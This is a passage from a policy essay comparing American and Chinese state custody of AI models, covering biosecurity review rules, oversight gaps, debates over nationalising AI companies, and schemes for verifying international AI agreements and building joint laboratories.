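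However, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new forms of biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a list of concern takes part. Los Alamos could run the virus model for the Pentagon without violating the policy, so its director could not cite it as a reason to refuse.

If somebody wants to make the virus, however, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the work is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If so, an independent panel reviews the plan, normally within 90 days. An agency can ask for an answer within 30 days if the research is critical to national security and its potential benefits exceed the risks. Even the faster review cannot approve research that meets the definition of dangerous. Federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed rules, and an earlier suspension of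 funding for such research continues until the new system is in place.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) points to a similar gap in newer rules on synthetic DNA. Since November 2026, anyone with federal life-science funding has had to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. The rules bind suppliers and buyers, but not necessarily the developers of design models. This makes some sense, because a predicted sequence does no harm until somebody makes it, and many predictions are wrong. But it leaves the custodian of the virus model to decide alone which questions to answer.

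In both countries, a director who wanted to refuse a defensive request would have to rely on judgement, contract terms or influential friends. The American director has more bodies to appeal to, and an American scientist who resigned in protest could publicly explain why, unless the work was secret.

#### Who would find out

The public might well hear about a defensive American project, as it did when the Pentagon and Livermore publicised GUIDE. If the Pentagon kept the project secret, the inspector general, the GAO and cleared members of Congress could still learn of it. The new review panel must publish a yearly report, but it may leave out anything that would harm national security. It would also have no reason to review a project that involved only computer work.

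In China, outsiders might notice a paper with both civilian and military authors or a purchase notice from the PLA. Article 86 of the Biosecurity Law applies the country's secrecy rules to biosecurity information that is a state secret. Party bodies might know about a secret project, but no independent auditor or court is likely to disclose it.

### The arguments over government custody

Most people who write about government custody are thinking of the leading American companies. Their arguments also apply to state laboratories, and the four cases give some idea of which arguments are sound.

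#### Security

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that companies are less secure than states and lack adequate safeguards against misuse. It proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would do its largest training runs at one site under several decision-makers.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson reply to this kind of proposal in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target, so rivals might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and staff to protect than several smaller projects together.

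Los Alamos provides evidence for both sides. It keeps o3 on a machine with no internet connection, which a company could hardly do with a product that millions of people use. But secret files from the laboratory have also turned up in a trailer. OpenAI kept the original weights when it delivered a copy to Los Alamos, so they can now be stolen from two places. Moving a model into state custody makes theft harder overall only if the company gives up its own copy, which no company has a commercial reason to do.

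#### Public purpose and sales pressure

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want the government to take over the two companies if investors abandon them. Their research arms would become something like national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and their data centres would be run like public utilities. The new bodies would take no money from advertisers, train only on properly licensed data and weigh the cost of each training run against its public benefit. Investors abandoning both companies looks unlikely for now, since Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest share offering on record. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs.

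Adam Thierer argues the opposite in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Once the state owns AI companies, he says, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical methods to develop, and competition is much better at discovering what works. He also sees a threat to free speech. He would deal with the risks through taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

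The Chinese laboratories suggest that prestige and industrial policy can hurry a publicly funded laboratory much as customers hurry a commercial one. Shanghai AI Laboratory gives its models away, so it does not depend on selling them, but it still boasted of their size and released them without publishing tests of biological misuse. In Shenzhen, city officials want the Cloud Brain to build up a market for Chinese chips. Schneier and Sanders's argument about access is better supported, because the Intern series and GeoGPT are free to scientists who could not pay for a commercial service.

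#### Concentrated power

Forethought researchers tentatively oppose a single Western project, mainly because of the power it would have, though they stress that they are very uncertain. Competing developers have both the skill to notice wrongdoing at a rival and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to the public to keep up, which spreads the benefits. A single project could adopt rules with similar effects, but its leaders or the government could drop them later. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) examines how to make such a project safer, and warns that a careless one could damage national security more than leaving AI to companies.

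A state can have many custodians, as China does, where provinces compete to build laboratories of national rank. But they all answer to one Party, so a laboratory in Hangzhou would gain little by exposing something in Shenzhen that Party leaders wanted to hide.

The US has 17 national laboratories and various contractors, but one department, the Department of Energy, and one president oversee them all. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic also put Livermore's access to Claude at risk. The president weakened a check on all 17 laboratories when he dismissed the department's inspector general.

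#### Military use and slowness

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay in the Cairo Review, finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry. American companies, by contrast, supply the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies with their best models. The claim about Chinese developers is too strong for some companies, since the PLA has bought from iFlytek's affiliate, but it fits the state laboratories better because they barely appear in the PLA's published contracts.

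Military use is easier to show at Los Alamos, where o3 went from general research to weapons work within a few months. This happened without any law changing or any contractor breaking a commitment, because nuclear weapons are the laboratory's main job.

The Cairo Review also argues that a nationalised developer could lose its best researchers and fall behind even with privileged access to computers. It says Beijing understands this and therefore prefers to steer companies through standards, purchases and computing power rather than take them over. The cases support this objection more clearly than any other. Zhejiang Lab could not match company salaries, Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably about half a year behind Alibaba in general ability, and Los Alamos cannot use a newer model until someone carries it in.

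A delay might be useful for the virus model if the custodian spent the time on safety tests. But state ownership does not guarantee even a delay. Shanghai AI Laboratory released three generations of scientific models in just over a year.

### A case for the Chinese arrangement and one against the American

The Chinese arrangement is easier to defend than its critics usually allow. The state funds scientific models that anyone in the world can study, change and keep, and a published model is as available to a hospital as it is to the army. The army also has its own medical researchers and supercomputing experts, so it has less need to take over a civilian laboratory. In the US, nuclear weapons scientists use the best-documented government copy of a leading model, and Genesis plans to vet all users of its platform.

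This defence is convincing for models of rocks, stars and weather. It is much weaker for the virus model, because publishing it would help armies and terrorist groups as well as hospitals. The defence also depends on Beijing continuing to favour open models, and on civilian laboratories not keeping private versions for the state.

The most serious objection to the American arrangement is that oversight is weakest where a model is most dangerous. The executive branch decides which uses are secret. Once it puts a model on a classified network, journalists, foreign scientists and most of Congress can no longer follow what happens to it. The company that made the model can hardly monitor it either, and the remaining inspectors cannot order changes.

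Even secret American work has inspectors, whereas Qiyuan Laboratory, which a general runs, has no known independent inspector. However, in 2006 the inspectors looked into the Los Alamos files only after local police had found them, and police are unlikely to discover the misuse of a model on a closed network.

### Could either government show the other what it holds?

Shanghai AI Laboratory and the US government's CAISI already test each other's public models. It is much harder for a government to show that it has no models beyond the public ones.

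Without some way of checking them, statements about secret AI models would probably meet the same disbelief as statements about biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, while American drug companies that feared for their trade secrets lobbied against it, and in 2001 the US rejected the draft. China has always denied developing biological weapons, according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*, but foreign suspicion has continued.

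#### What inspection would require

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country uses its large AI computers as declared, and that it has no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

If Peng Cheng declared a training run on Cloud Brain III, for example, an inspection might go like this:

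1. The laboratory hands over a protected record of the code, data and weights, in a form that inspectors can test but not steal.
2. A small computer that both countries have secured repeats parts of the run and compares the results with the record.
3. Power meters or devices on the cables between the chips show whether the rest of the machine was busy with something else.
4. Inspectors interview staff, who also have a safe way to report violations.
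5. Each country's intelligence agencies look for data centres that the other has not declared.

The chips could also log their own work. This would give the most detailed record, but it would require the US to trust Huawei and China to trust Nvidia, which is unlikely.

Baker and colleagues believe that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation, though they would fail if participants were loyal enough or lied well enough. Much of the technical equipment does not exist yet, and it would probably need much more research to stop a determined state from getting round it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful, because physical inspections of data centres can often replace missing technology. The US might accept Chinese inspectors at the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge, where foreign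 scientists already compete for computing time. It would not let them near the classified network at Los Alamos, and China would presumably protect Qiyuan in the same way.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, goes further. It would oblige a joint technical body to give the US and China all its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results unfiltered, so that each country could reach its own verdict. Each side would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and similar means of observation, a provision borrowed from Cold War arms treaties.

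These schemes would probably not cover the virus model. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, to protect smaller users' privacy. Training a model with ten billion parameters, the size of Zhejiang Lab's genome model, on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^22 operations. A thousand chips like Huawei's 910C, running at 40 percent of their rated speed, would finish that in a little over two days. Retraining a published model would take even less computation. Inspection could therefore work for the largest general models but miss some of the most dangerous scientific ones.

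#### Joint laboratories

A government could also reassure a rival by building a model with it. The allied partnership proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would not reassure China in this way, because China would be outside it. The same proposal warns, however, that other states may see a purely national project as a threat. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* weighs the advantages and drawbacks of a broader project and includes a draft treaty in plain English.

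Any joint laboratory would have to settle who holds the model's weights. If each country kept a copy, either could use it for any purpose, as Huawei and Peng Cheng perhaps can with PanGu-alpha. A single encrypted copy that needed a key from each side would prevent this, but then either government could stop all work by withholding its key. The partners would also need a rule for releasing the model, since the US vets users of its Genesis platform while China's policy favours publication.

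American law is another obstacle. The U.S. government's July policy exempts computational biology only when no country or organisation of concern takes part, and the executive order behind it lists China as an example. American scientists could therefore use federal money to run the virus model with the Pentagon but not with a laboratory in Shenzhen, even if the joint work was meant to show both governments that the model was harmless. Peng Cheng's place on the Entity List would complicate any project that involved sending it American chips or software.

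The Cairo Review expects US–China talks to produce little more than narrow understandings about catastrophic risks and a way to communicate after an incident. A shared model of the virus would be a poor starting point for anything more ambitious. Fusion energy would be easier, because both countries are already among the seven partners building ITER, an experimental reactor in southern France.
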